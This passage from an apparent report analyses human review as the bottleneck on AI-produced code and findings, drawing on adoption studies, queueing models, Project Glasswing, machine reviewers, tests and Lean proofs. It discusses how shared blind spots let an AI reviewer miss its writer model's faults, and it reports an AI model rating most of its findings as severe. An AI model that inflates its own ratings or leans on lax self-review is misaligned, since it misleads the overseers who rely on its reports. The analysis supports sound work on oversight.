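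They summarise the pattern as an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort at the next. At that value, even unlimited code would raise final output by only a finite amount. Tadepalli used a much higher value, 0.61, for AI research. Using 0.25 in his formula would reduce the limit with 80% of tasks automated from about 62 to about 8.5. The two models divide up the work differently, so this comparison is only a rough guide to how much the elasticity matters.

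Demirer and colleagues obtained the 0.25 by fitting a model in which human effort holds back each later stage. The number measures how much the gains shrink from one stage to the next, but it cannot show that people cause the shrinkage. The developers matched with AI adopters also come from a year earlier, so anything else that changed during that year could look like an effect of AI. To test for this, the researchers ran the same analysis on coding tools without AI, and they found that adopters and their matches had followed similar trends before adoption.

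### A company that doubled its pull requests

The third study appears at first to show a firm that got past the limit. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed an unnamed company that sells customer-support software to other businesses. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told several hundred engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within 12 months. The company paid for unlimited use of AI tools. It gave the researchers data on 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

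The company reached its target in the tenth month. Active developers submitted an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Not all of that increase is due to AI. He and his colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adoption, and with that of other developers at the company in the same month. Their preferred estimate is that AI raised a developer's output by 46% at April 2026 levels of use. The average effect over all months since adoption is less certain. Estimates range from 14% to 42% depending on the method, and one of the stricter methods gives a result that isn't statistically significant.

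In a study by He and colleagues, the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, even though a target for pull requests should encourage engineers to split their work into smaller ones. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the increase. New features and bug fixes grew faster than routine maintenance. But the researchers had no access to the company's issue tracker, so they couldn't count finished features.

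Review did not keep up with the number of pull requests. The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many, while the number of reviewers grew by half, so the number per reviewer about doubled. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%.

Human reviewers also commented on a smaller share of pull requests, about 39% before the surge and about 21% by the end. Because there were 3.1 times as many pull requests, the number with a written comment still rose by about 67%, not much more than the number of reviewers did. The median reviewer commented on about three a month throughout, but approved twice as many without comment as before. Careful review seems to have grown roughly in line with the number of reviewers, as expected if their time limits how much they can review.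 The company let the rest through with less scrutiny, and the number of pull requests that no human reviewed grew about ninefold.

Pull requests that received a written comment took longer. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of these needed at least 63 hours from the first saved change to merging. That threshold peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 hours in 2026. For all pull requests, the same measure rose and then fell, because fewer of them went through careful review.

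He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although it fell gradually from 91% to 85%. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly. Neither figure is a strong measure of quality. Reviewers who approve more without comment will merge about as much as before, even if the code gets worse, and people won't undo a change if they haven't noticed its fault. The researchers also looked for a rise in bug fixes shortly after AI-written changes and found none beyond the general increase in activity. They conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but they cannot rule out slower damage.

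### Whether the company contradicts the other two studies

The doubling of pull requests in the study by He and colleagues is compatible with the other two studies, where pull requests also rose. Chen and Stratton found that finished issues rose much less than pull requests, and Demirer and colleagues found the same for releases. The study by He and colleagues measured neither finished issues nor releases, so the company may also have finished far fewer additional features than its pull requests suggest.

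The company's circumstances partly explain the size of the increase. It had unlimited AI budgets, a public target and many new projects, while the 35.7% in Chen and Stratton's study is an average over hundreds of firms. Adopting AI raised the output of the company's developers by 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, and the 12% increase is not statistically significant.

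The company also relaxed the rule that creates the ceiling, which is that people check every change before the firm uses it. With 50% more reviewers, it could have merged about 50% more pull requests if people had still reviewed 89% of them and the load per reviewer had stayed the same. Instead, it merged almost three times as many as before.

The studies seem to differ on how reviewers respond to the extra load, but their findings could both be true. Woodruff takes Chen and Stratton's results to mean that the typical firm reviews more rigorously, whereas He and colleagues found more approvals without comments. The average number of comments per pull request can rise even as more pull requests receive none. To settle this, Chen and Stratton would need to report what share of pull requests received no written comment before and after firms adopted agents.

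### Other possible constraints

Longer reviews do not by themselves reduce a firm's output. *AI agents are great at writing new code* (Hale 2026) reports that the average review time in the October data rose from about 7 days to 10.5. A firm whose changes all arrive three and a half days later can still deliver as many per month. Review reduces output only if unreviewed work keeps piling up, if reviewers reject more work, or if reviewing takes people away from other necessary work.

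The increase in review time is therefore weaker evidence that review limits output than it seems. Chen and Stratton's labour estimates are better evidence, since they show people moving into review. Even so, the November figures imply about 19% more pull requests for each finished issue. This could be because some pull requests are rejected, or because developers divide issues into more steps now that each step takes little work.

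Results from earlier AI tools give another reason for doubt. When Jellyfish announced a preliminary version of Chen and Stratton's study, covering 500 companies, it reported that pull requests were moving through firms faster than before, but the researchers found no significant increase in finished features. Slower review can't explain that result. Jellyfish suggested that many teams had already been waiting for requirements, design decisions, testing or deployment, and that engineers had used some of the time they saved for more thorough work. The November version of the study also finds that the older assistants had almost no effect on finished issues.

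Testing is the most serious rival explanation, and it is hard to separate from review because they happen close together. O'Reilly's *coding was never a bottleneck* cites data on 28 million runs from CircleCI, a service that builds and tests code automatically. Activity rose sharply on the separate copies of the code where developers try out changes, while the amount reaching the main version stayed flat or fell. Either overloaded reviewers or failing tests would produce that pattern. The article also reports that Fiona Fung, a director of engineering for Anthropic's Claude Code, named verification, code review and security as the new bottlenecks for her team.

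Batching mainly affects the results of Demirer and colleagues. A team that releases a new version every two weeks will still release 26 a year if AI doubles the number of finished changes. Each release will contain more changes, but a count of releases would show no gain. Batching affects counts of completed issues less because teams complete issues one by one, although some teams mark an issue as finished only after a release.

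Weak demand limits the value of software more than it limits the amount produced. Demirer and colleagues examined the Apple App Store, the Google Play Store, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge, an older site for downloading programs. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, though hardly at all on SourceForge. Total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen in any of the four, and a growing share of new apps attract almost no users. Either the additional apps are poor, or people need more time to discover them. More review hours would do little to help people discover apps, and would reduce the number of poor apps only if reviewers judged whether an app was worth building.

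A firm could tell these explanations apart with better records, because each possible constraint would leave unfinished work at a different stage. For every change, it would need to record when the author submitted it, when it passed the automatic tests, when a reviewer started and stopped reading, when the team merged it and when users received it.

| Main constraint | Where unfinished work builds up | Likely effect of adding qualified reviewers |
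|---|---|---|
| Review | Changes that have passed the tests and are waiting for a person | More finished issues per month |
| Testing | Changes that are waiting for tests or failing them | Little change |
| Release schedule | Merged changes that users don't have yet | Larger releases, but no more of them |
| Weak demand | Finished features that few people use | Little change in use |

Timestamps alone might still mislead, because a busy firm can have several queues at once. A more convincing test would be for a company to give randomly chosen teams extra review hours from people who know their code, then compare how many issues each team finished and how many faults turned up later. If review is the constraint, teams with the extra hours should finish more issues without letting more faults through.

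The company that He and colleagues studied made a related change by letting more code bypass its human reviewers, and the number of merged pull requests kept rising. That suggests review had been limiting how much code it could merge. But the company also began using AI more heavily at the same time, which could also explain the rise. Without a count of finished features, it is impossible to tell whether customers got more software.

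## What happens when AI output arrives faster than people can check it?

Waits for review become long well before AI produces as much as people can check, because outputs arrive unevenly and some take much longer to check than others. An expert with nothing to check on Monday morning can't save those hours for Thursday, when six outputs arrive together.

*Queue & AI*, published by Silvia Bartolucci and Pierpaolo Vivo in May 2026, models offices that use AI for drafts and shows how quickly the waits grow. It uses a standard formula from queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines.

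### Waiting time near the ceiling

The formula depends on how busy the reviewer is and how much her checking times vary. Utilisation, ρ, is the share of her review hours that incoming work takes up. If λ outputs arrive per week, each takes m hours to check on average, and she has C review hours a week, then ρ = λm/C. The usual measure of variability is the squared coefficient of variation, c², which is the variance of the checking time divided by the square of its average. It is 0 if every check takes the same time, and 1 if the standard deviation equals the average.

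If outputs arrive at random, the average number of working hours an output waits before the reviewer starts on it is

W = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × m

The congestion factor, ρ/(1 − ρ), is the ratio of her busy time to her spare time. She needs spare time to clear a backlog, so the factor rises steeply as that time runs out. The variability factor, (1 + c²)/2, accounts for a new output being more likely to arrive during a long check than during a short one. The average checking time, m, sets the scale, so if every check took twice as long at the same utilisation, every wait would double.

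Suppose one reviewer has 40 hours a week, a check takes an hour on average, and c² is 1.

| Outputs per week | Utilisation | Congestion factor | Average wait in working hours | Average number waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 75% | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 32 | 80% | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 36 | 90% | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| 38 | 95% | 19 | 19 | 18 |
| 39 | 97.5% | 39 | 39 | 38 |

Going from 30 outputs a week to 38 raises throughput by 27% but makes the average wait for review more than six times as long. At 40 outputs a week, the average wait keeps growing instead of levelling off. If an organisation can tolerate an average wait of at most four hours, its reviewer can take on only 32 outputs a week, despite having time to check 40. Adding an equally qualified second reviewer at 38 outputs a week would cut the average wait from 19 hours to less than half an hour, but each reviewer would have no checking to do for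 about half the week.

The wait is also shorter when checks take similar amounts of time. If every check took exactly an hour, the wait at 38 outputs would be 9.5 hours instead of 19. The wait is longer when output arrives in bursts, such as when an agent works overnight and delivers everything in the morning. An approximation for uneven arrivals replaces the 1 in the variability factor with the squared coefficient of variation of the gaps between arrivals. If that value is 4, the wait at 38 outputs rises from 19 hours to about 48.

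The formula assumes that work arrives whether or not the reviewer has time for it, as insurance claims and customer requests do. A team that chooses what its AI works on can wait to start the next task until a reviewer is nearly free. It still can't accept more work than its reviewers can check, but it avoids a long queue of finished drafts.

### Faster handling, longer queues

So far the example counts only the time for the check itself. Some errors escape the reviewer and later return as rework, meaning the extra human time people spend correcting them, answering complaints or repairing the damage. If the reviewer spends r hours on a check, a share p of outputs contains an error that escapes, and each such error costs R hours of rework on average, the human time per task is

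τ = r + pR

Bartolucci and Vivo illustrate this with tasks that take an hour by hand. With AI, each takes half an hour to review, but errors escape review in 15% of cases and take about 2 hours 20 minutes each to rework. This brings the average to 51 minutes per task, so the team can complete at most 1.18 times as many tasks as it could by hand, not the twice as many it would expect if it counted only review time.

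Rework also makes the time per task less predictable. Most tasks take half an hour, but a few take nearly three hours, so c² rises from 0.10 to 1.25. For a team with 40 hours a week, the AI lengthens the average wait when fewer than about 30 tasks arrive per week. At 20 tasks, it raises the wait from 33 minutes to 42. At 38 tasks, it cuts the wait from about 10.5 hours to about 4, because the time it saves keeps the team further from its limit.

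The effect is real but small in the example. The AI lengthens the average wait by at most about 10 minutes but shortens the handling of each task by 9, so a task takes at most about a minute longer from arrival to completion than it would by hand.

The effect matters more when escaped errors are rare but each adds many hours of work. If errors escape in only 5% of tasks and each adds 7 hours, the average is still 0.85 hours per task. But the wait at 20 tasks a week is now 80 minutes, and the AI lengthens the queue at any volume below about 37 tasks a week. A manager who saw only average handling times could not tell the two cases apart.

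### Why overloaded reviewers check less

A reviewer with a long queue can also spend less time on each output. Bartolucci and Vivo show that this can be a rational choice, even for a reviewer who is neither careless nor too trusting. They assume that she can estimate from a quick look how likely a draft is to contain an error. She then checks it only if that risk is above

π* = θ/(κK)

Here θ is the loss from using an hour of her time while other work waits, K is the loss if an error escapes, and κ measures how quickly checking reduces the remaining risk. As in Lijo's model, she passes drafts whose risk is below the threshold without checking them, and checks the others only until their risk falls to that level.

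A longer queue raises θ, and with it the threshold, which is the risk of error below which a draft goes unchecked. In one of Bartolucci and Vivo's simulations, the number of drafts stays the same but risky ones become more common, and the threshold rises from about 11% to 33%. A draft with a 30% risk of error would have received about half an hour of checking before the change but receives none after it. Reviewers therefore become less strict when more of the drafts are faulty. The equations can also have more than one solution for the same workload. Bartolucci and Vivo report the least congested one, but others are badly congested and have even higher thresholds.

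Whether this is good for the organisation depends on K. If customers or another department have to deal with an error that gets through, the reviewer may count only part of the loss and check too little. Her team's figures will look good because someone else does the rework. Deliberate sampling also leaves some outputs unchecked, but in that case the organisation has decided how much risk to take.

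Some evidence suggests that people behave this way. Patent examiners with less time per application search less and grant more, and reviewers at the company that doubled its pull requests approved more of them without comment. The finding that firms reviewed more slowly and more thoroughly after adopting agents seems to contradict this, but it can also fit the model, since drafts that look riskier get longer checks.

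### When AI can relieve an overloaded team

If a team receives more work than it can do by hand, its backlog keeps growing. AI can stop the growth only if review plus expected rework takes less human time than doing the task by hand. In the example with half-hour reviews and rework of 2 hours 20 minutes, this condition holds if errors get past review in fewer than about 21% of cases. Above that rate, giving the AI more tasks makes the overload worse, even if the AI drafts instantly.

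The team must also give the AI enough of its tasks. If a task takes τ_H hours by hand and τ_A hours with AI, including rework, the share that goes to the AI has to exceed

x = (λτ_H − C)/(λ(τ_H − τ_A))

Suppose 45 one-hour tasks arrive each week, the team has 40 hours, and AI cuts the human time to 0.85 hours per task. To keep up, the team has to use AI for more than 74% of the tasks. If 50 tasks arrive, using AI for all of them isn't enough, because they would take 42.5 hours. If the team uses AI for only slightly more than the required share, tasks still wait a very long time because the team is working close to full capacity.

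Bartolucci and Vivo leave fitting the model to workplace data for future work, so we can't tell from their numbers how often the outcomes they describe occur. The variability of human time under AI would be the hardest quantity to measure, because it depends on rare, serious failures that may appear months later. The model also treats all reviewers as one pool and all tasks as alike. In a real office, senior staff may be overloaded while junior staff have time to spare, and a manager can give the AI only the tasks it handles well.

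### Do people improve the AI's work?

In the model, more checking always improves the result. A Yale trial, reported in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025), casts some doubt on this assumption. Merali randomly assigned more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers to do short professional tasks either without AI or with one of 13 language models of different strengths. Experienced professionals then graded the results out of 7.

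For analysis and writing tasks, Merali also had the graders assess answers that the models produced alone. Those grades rose with the strength of the model, from about 3.5 for the weakest to above 6 for the best. People without AI averaged 3.52. People with AI averaged about 4.35, with no detectable difference between models. Their work was better than what the weak models produced alone but clearly worse than what the strongest models did.

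People still finished faster with stronger models. Each year of model progress cut completion time by about 8% across all the tasks. But the gain in quality disappeared, and Merali concludes that people pull very good output back towards their own level.

A grade of 5 or more doubled the participants' pay, so they had good reason to hand in their best work. With the best models, most would probably have earned the bonus by submitting the AI's answer unchanged. That suggests they didn't recognise how good it was, or didn't ask for a complete answer.

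The trial doesn't settle which, because the participants worked with a chatbot from the start instead of reviewing a finished draft. Some of the loss may come from poor instructions to the AI. The tasks were also short, at 26 minutes on average, and a grade for overall quality doesn't show how many errors people caught or missed. The trial does show that having a person involved doesn't guarantee a better result, particularly when the AI is better at the task than the person.

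In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), participants edited scientific abstracts without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. They changed about 63 fewer characters in the AI-written abstracts, and they edited less when they found the text more readable. Editing less makes sense if the text is better, but a readable draft can still be wrong.

*Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) also found that human revision did not improve the final quality of abstracts, despite an average of 300 edits per session. The AI-written abstracts were less coherent as a whole than the human ones, even after editing. Editing helped most in the weakest passages. This suggests that review time helps most when a draft is visibly poor, and may help least when the text is fluent but has a hidden fault. Neither study tested whether people can find factual errors, or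 how they check work when they have a long queue.

### Project Glasswing

Software security is a large example of AI output arriving faster than people can deal with it. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to its Claude Mythos Preview model so they can find vulnerabilities, software flaws that attackers can exploit. Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone may use and whose maintainers are often volunteers.

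By 22 May the model had reported 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in these projects, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The model rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. People, mostly at six outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of those and found that 90.6% were real. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws. Some maintainers had asked the company to slow down because they needed more time to design patches.

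Anthropic gives three reasons for the low number of patches: many reports were recent, it had probably missed some unannounced patches, and maintainers were already overloaded. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, found the lack of patches odd and criticised the company for withholding the details that would let others check its figures. Withholding some details is normal practice, since publishing a flaw before there is a patch helps attackers, but it means outsiders have to rely largely on Anthropic's own counts.

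The gap had widened by November. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that findings rose from 26,153 in early September to 37,966 on 2 November, while Anthropic's public list of individual findings gained only 15 that it marked as fixed, for a total of 217. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, and Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) shows that the company chose the less favourable of two counts. Anthropic's dashboard, which also includes patches from maintainers who never replied to the report, gives 629, up from 421 in September according to Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026). By that count, maintainers patched roughly 200 flaws while the AI found nearly 12,000 more candidates.

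Both the outside security firms that check the findings and the maintainers who patch them limit the number of patches, though only the checking is review in the strict sense. The firms had checked only 6,376 of the findings, about 17%, and maintainers had patched only about an eighth of the 5,087 that Anthropic had reported to them. More review hours at the firms would give maintainers more confirmed reports, but would probably not lead to many more patches unless maintainers now lose much of their time to false alarms.

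Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that Anthropic said in October it was still "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings", meaning the security flaws Glasswing had found. Anthropic had sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked to receive everything. Skipping its own check speeds up reporting but leaves the review to the maintainers.

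Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, rejected 19 of 34 published reports as not being vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low in severity. Nine are still open. The confirmed share is far below the 94.2% of findings that Anthropic says are real, but that figure covers only findings that outside firms have checked, and it counts duplicates and flaws that maintainers choose not to fix. Results from one project can't show how accurate the other unchecked reports are.

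An overloaded maintainer would like to start with the most dangerous flaws, as the reviewer in Bartolucci and Vivo's model starts with risky drafts. The AI's own ratings are little help. Garrity found that, among findings rated by both Claude and maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. If nearly every finding is rated urgent, the maintainer has to read the reports to prioritize them.

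Waiting also makes some of the work worthless, which the queueing model leaves out. Between September and November, the number of findings marked as duplicates rose from 2 to more than 1,650. VulnCheck attributes this to the delay, because the longer a finding waits, the more likely someone else is to report or fix the flaw first. Any time people had already spent checking those findings was partly wasted.

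Patching goes much faster where an organisation fixes its own code. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Business customers of another Anthropic tool patched more than 2,100 in three weeks, which Anthropic says was largely because they didn't have to go through volunteer maintainers. Cornelißen, who runs his own small AI-based search for vulnerabilities, reports that open-source maintainers have fixed 80% of his 120 findings. He checks each finding and attaches evidence that the maintainer can reproduce before he sends it. The time this takes limits how many he can report, but it leaves the maintainers with much less to check.

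## How far can human checking per output be reduced?

An organisation that can't find more review hours can try to use fewer per output. For the expert in the running example, who spends 2 hours checking each result of a 10-hour task, the speedup 1/(a + v/q) is 4 if every result passes. If she could check a result in 12 minutes, the speedup would be about 14, and if she didn't have to check at all, it would be 20.

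To get closer to 20, some firms and laboratories hand the checking to another AI system, a test or a proof checker. Others have people check only some of the outputs, or only part of each one. These methods save time but also let errors through, and the time saved is much easier to measure than the errors.

### Review by another AI system

A machine reviewer can check outputs before the expert does, or it can replace her. In the first case, it sends faulty outputs back to the AI before she spends time on them, so she accepts a larger share of the outputs she sees. Suppose half of the outputs are faulty, and the machine reviewer catches a third of the faults without rejecting good work. The expert then accepts 60% of the outputs that reach her instead of 50%, and her speedup rises from 2.2 to 2.6. If the machine reviewer catches 90% of the faults, her speedup is 3.7. The speedup can't exceed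 4, because she still spends 2 hours on every result she accepts.

If the machine reviewer replaces her, her speedup rises to 20, but every fault it misses goes into use.

Claude now checks every proposed change to Anthropic's code for bugs and security flaws before the change can merge. In a retrospective analysis, Anthropic found that this review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chat website, before they reached users.

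The one-third figure covers only bugs that had already escaped Anthropic's existing checks. These were probably harder to spot than most, so Claude may catch more than a third of ordinary bugs. But Anthropic does not report the number of false alarms, and a reviewer that flagged every change would have caught all of these bugs without saving any time. The result is a good reason to add a machine reviewer to human review, but not to drop human review, since two-thirds of these bugs would have escaped both.

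Willison (2026), in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, asked the two team members how they decide where people can stop reviewing. A code owner reviews every change to the most critical parts of the product. In the outer layers, the machine reviewer now does the whole review. The team took more than six months to reach this point. People reviewed everything at first, then stopped reviewing changes to particular files once the machine reviewer was "catching 100% of the issues there". When a change causes an incident, the team adds it to a test set for future versions of the reviewer.

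This approach is sensible, but the 100% is weak evidence without the number of faults it is based on. If the machine reviewer had caught all of 20 known faults, its true catch rate could still plausibly be as low as 86%. To be 95% confident that it catches at least 99% of faults, the team would need to see it catch all of about 300 known faults. The comparison also leaves out any faults that both people and the machine missed.

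Such evidence builds up slowly because faults are rare. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, gives the example of 1,000 outputs, 20 of them faulty. A random sample of 100 contains about two faulty outputs, so one miss cuts the estimated catch rate from 100% to 50%. A team can deliberately include more faulty outputs in its sample, as long as it corrects for this when estimating how often faults occur.

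### Faults that the writer and the reviewer share

Anthropic's retrospective also provides little evidence of how well Claude reviews its own code, because the company describes the bugs as its engineers' mistakes. Claude may do worse on code it wrote itself, since a model that misunderstood a requirement while writing the code may misunderstand it again during review.

Suppose 5% of changes are faulty and an AI reviewer misses one fault in ten. If its misses are unrelated to how the faults arose, 0.5% of all changes go into use with a fault. But if half of the faults come from misunderstandings that the reviewer shares with the model that wrote the changes, and it misses all of those and one in ten of the rest, the rate is 2.75%, more than five times as high. Another reviewer based on the same model would miss the shared faults too, so it would lower the rate by at most 0.25 percentage points.

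High agreement between graders can hide missed faults. In another of Jarmak's examples, two graders judge 100 outputs. They both pass 85 and both fail 5, and each fails 5 that the other passes. They agree on 90% of the outputs, but two graders who each failed a random 10% would agree on 82%. If one grader is an expert who is always right and the other is a machine, the machine has missed half of the faults.

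An AI reviewer is less likely to repeat the writer's mistake if it has evidence besides the code. For example, the Claude Code team has an environment where Claude can operate and test the product. A crash during such a test shows that the program has a fault, even if the model missed it when writing the code.

Shared mistakes can also distort measurements of the acceptance rate. According to Anthropic, Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another Claude model judged whether each session had succeeded. If that model misses the same faults as the model that did the work, an expert who checked carefully would accept fewer than 76% of the sessions.

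### Tests and fixed metrics

A test replaces reading the output with running it. An expert has to write the test or find a good one, which adds to the specification share (a). The test can then check thousands of outputs without taking more of her time. This lowers the review share (v) for the work the test covers and raises the acceptance rate (q) of the outputs that reach her.

Reducing human checking works best when success can be measured with a number. Anthropic gives each new Claude model the same code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code faster while still passing fixed correctness checks. Nobody has to read the attempts that Claude throws away. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average, and in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.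 Anthropic warns that the figures depend on how much room for improvement the original code leaves, so they don't predict speedups in real training.

Rewriting an existing program is a similar case, because the old version shows what the new one should do. Jarred Sumner ported Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, to the programming language Rust in 11 days, and the port came to 535,496 lines. At 500 lines an hour, one person would need about 27 working weeks to read it. Thariq Shihipar of the Claude Code team told Willison that rewriting a program is now worthwhile if it has a good test suite. Shihipar added that the old code may be the only complete description of what the program should do. Anthropic appears to have shipped Claude Code on the new Bun to everyone since 17 June.

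Another of Anthropic's rewrites shows how misleading a test suite can be. In about a week, Claude wrote a first version of the core of the company's new API, the service through which other programs use its models. Menow's *Claude a aidé Anthropic à réécrire son API* reports that in April about 98% of the tests passed, but only about a quarter of the inputs matched when engineers compared the new version with the old one on traffic. One difference in a common step can affect most requests yet cause only a few tests to fail. The engineers also found more than a hundred places where the rewritten tests were less strict than the originals.

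Comparing the two versions was difficult because a language model can answer the same request differently each time. The engineers ran the model once and replayed its answer through the new version, so any remaining difference came from the surrounding code. Agents proposed corrections, and people reviewed them. The whole process took months. Because of the tests, people did not have to read everything, but they still had to find out what the tests had missed.

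Anthropic combined a fixed metric with human approval when it sped up claude.ai. Help Net Security's *Claude.ai is about 3x faster after 3,000+ changes* reports that Anthropic's engineers took two weeks in August 2026 to make the website and desktop app about three times faster. Claude found the slow parts and wrote the fixes. Running times vary too much between runs to serve as a test, so Claude counted processor instructions. In one heavily used part of the code, cutting instructions by 48% reduced the running time by 78%. An automatic check then rejected any change that raised the count again.

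The instruction count can't show whether a change breaks something else, so the human approvals matter. People approved all of the more than 3,000 changes, but the number of approvals doesn't show how long they spent on each one. At 10 minutes each, the reviews would have taken 500 hours, or the full working time of about six people for the two weeks. At one minute each, they would have taken 50 hours, but hardly anyone can check unfamiliar code in a minute.

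Anthropic says that none of the changes caused an incident that affected customers, and that it didn't have to roll any back. If so, the risk of such an incident was probably below 0.1% per change. That is a good record, although it doesn't count faults that nobody has noticed yet.

The team also made errors easier to undo. It put risky changes behind feature flags, which are switches that turn a change off without a new release, and released the riskiest changes to employees first. If a switch cut the time to undo a missed error in Lijo's example from 10 hours to one, checking would be worthwhile only if more than 10% of drafts were faulty, up from 0.85%. But someone has to notice the error before the change can be turned off, and turning it off doesn't undo a data leak.

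Some errors are hard to notice even in use. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* describes a March 2026 change to Claude Code that should have deleted old reasoning once, after an hour of inactivity. Because of a coding error, it kept deleting Claude's reasoning at every later turn. The error got past Anthropic's reviews and stayed in the product for 15 days. Nothing crashed, but users noticed that Claude had become forgetful, which was hard to tell from its normal variation.

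### Formal proof

A proof covers every case, including those nobody thought to test. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, an author writes a theorem and its proof in formal notation, and a program checks that each step follows from what came before. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an AI model, many with Lean proofs.

If Lean accepts a proof, a mathematician doesn't have to check its steps. She still has to read the theorem, because the formal statement may differ from the claim in the manuscript. Definitions need particular care because a familiar formula may not mean what she expects. For natural numbers in Lean, 3 − 5 equals 0, and dividing any number by zero also gives 0. A theorem about all objects with certain properties is trivially true if no such object exists. She also has to make sure that the proof doesn't rely on an extra axiom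 or an unproved step, though Lean can list these. Lean can't determine whether the result is new or worth knowing.

This can greatly reduce checking time. Suppose a mathematician needs 50 hours to check a full proof but only 2 to read the statement and its definitions. Checking 722 proofs would take about 36,000 hours, or 20 working years, while reading their statements and definitions would take less than one working year. These times are illustrative, and the statement of a theorem that depends on dozens of new definitions could take far longer than 2 hours to read.

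Manuscripts without a Lean proof would soon take up most of the checking time. If a quarter of the 722 had no such proof, checking those would take about 9,000 hours, roughly eight times as long as reading the statements of all the others. A formal proof reduces v in the formula only for the results that have one.

Outside mathematicians who have the Lean files can run the checker on a proof themselves instead of trusting OpenAI, and this takes almost no review time. But confirming that OpenAI proved what the manuscript claims takes a specialist who knows what the definitions should be, and checking a few hundred results from different fields requires many such specialists.

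Proof is harder to use outside mathematics. A programmer who wants to prove that software is correct must first define "correct" formally, which increases a and offsets part of the reduction in v. Nobody can write such a formal definition for a market analysis.

### Sampling and sorting by risk

People can also leave some outputs unchecked. Suppose an AI produces 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are faulty, and an expert needs an hour to check each output and never misses a fault. If she checks a random 10%, she spends 100 hours, finds five faults on average and leaves 45 in use. Sampling at this rate cuts v to a tenth, but on average it lets through nine out of ten faults of every kind.

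She finds one fault per 20 hours of random checking, whether she does 100 checks or 1,000. If a fault that gets through takes more than 20 hours to fix, she should check everything, but if it takes less, she would save time by checking nothing and fixing the faults later. Sampling is therefore a poor way to remove faults and is mainly useful for estimating how common they are. The estimate is rough, since she will usually find between one and nine faults in 100 checks, but it is enough to recognise a very bad batch and send all of it back.

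She can do much better if she knows where to look.

| Who checks what | Expert hours | Faults left in use |
|---|---|---|
| The expert checks everything | 1,000 | 0 |
| The expert checks a random 10% | 100 | 45 |
| The expert checks the riskiest 10%, which contain 60% of the faults | 100 | 20 |
| A machine reviewer that catches a third of the faults checks everything | 0 | 33 |

The result for the riskiest 10% depends entirely on the assumed 60%. If the sorting were no better than chance, it would leave 45 faults, the same number as random sampling. Claude's severity ratings in Project Glasswing were too uniform to help with the sorting.

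Simple rules can be more reliable. According to @IT, a Japanese trade publication, Anthropic's code-review tool can distinguish changes that affect only comments from changes to sensitive logic. Comments are notes for human readers, so a change to them normally can't break the program. The Claude Code team's division into a core and outer layers is based instead on how much damage a fault could do.

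Small changes can still be risky. In April, Anthropic added a short instruction to Claude Code telling the model to keep its answers brief. Broader tests later showed that the instruction had lowered quality by 3%, and the company removed it four days after adding it.

Mistakes in the sorting are also hard to find. In the example, 20 faults remain among the 900 outputs that nobody checks. If the expert spent another 20 hours checking a random sample of them, she would have almost a two-in-three chance of finding no faults, and might wrongly conclude that the sorting works perfectly. She would need to repeat these checks over many batches to learn what the sorting misses.

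### One check for several steps

Chaining several AI steps reduces the number of checks because a person reviews only the last output. In the model of Demirer and colleagues, a firm may even give the AI a step that a person would do better, because having a person do it would split the chain and add another check.

Suppose a person checks only the final result of an n-step chain, and the AI repeats the whole chain until the result passes. If the AI gets each step right with probability s, this takes 1/sⁿ checks on average, or 1/(nsⁿ) per step. Checks per step are lowest when n is about 1/(1 − s). At 95% per step, the best chain has about 20 steps and needs 0.14 checks per step, compared with 1.05 if a person checks each step. At 99%, the best chain has about 100 steps and needs 0.027 checks per step. So in this model, a fivefold drop in the AI's error rate cuts checking about fivefold.

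In the formula, a longer chain lowers v, because one check covers more work, but it also lowers q. At the best length, a little over a third of chains succeed, so the AI has to do the work almost three times on average. That is acceptable if computing is cheap and the work isn't urgent.

The calculation assumes that the expert can detect a fault from any step by checking the final output. Suppose she finds every fault from the last step but only half of those from earlier ones. If there are five steps and each is done correctly 95% of the time, about 10% of the results she accepts would be faulty. She would accept 86% of results, compared with 77% if she found every fault, so missing faults would make her records look better.

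Chaining also helps only where the AI's steps are next to each other. Demirer and colleagues contrast a lecturer, who can have an AI do the background research, slides and examples in one go, with a tutor, who has to respond to the student between steps. In their data, occupations whose AI-suitable steps are more scattered use AI for fewer of those steps, and a step is more likely to be done by AI if the steps around it are. These results suggest that chaining influences how people use AI. However, a language model put each occupation's steps in order, and the data don't cover review hours or missed errors.

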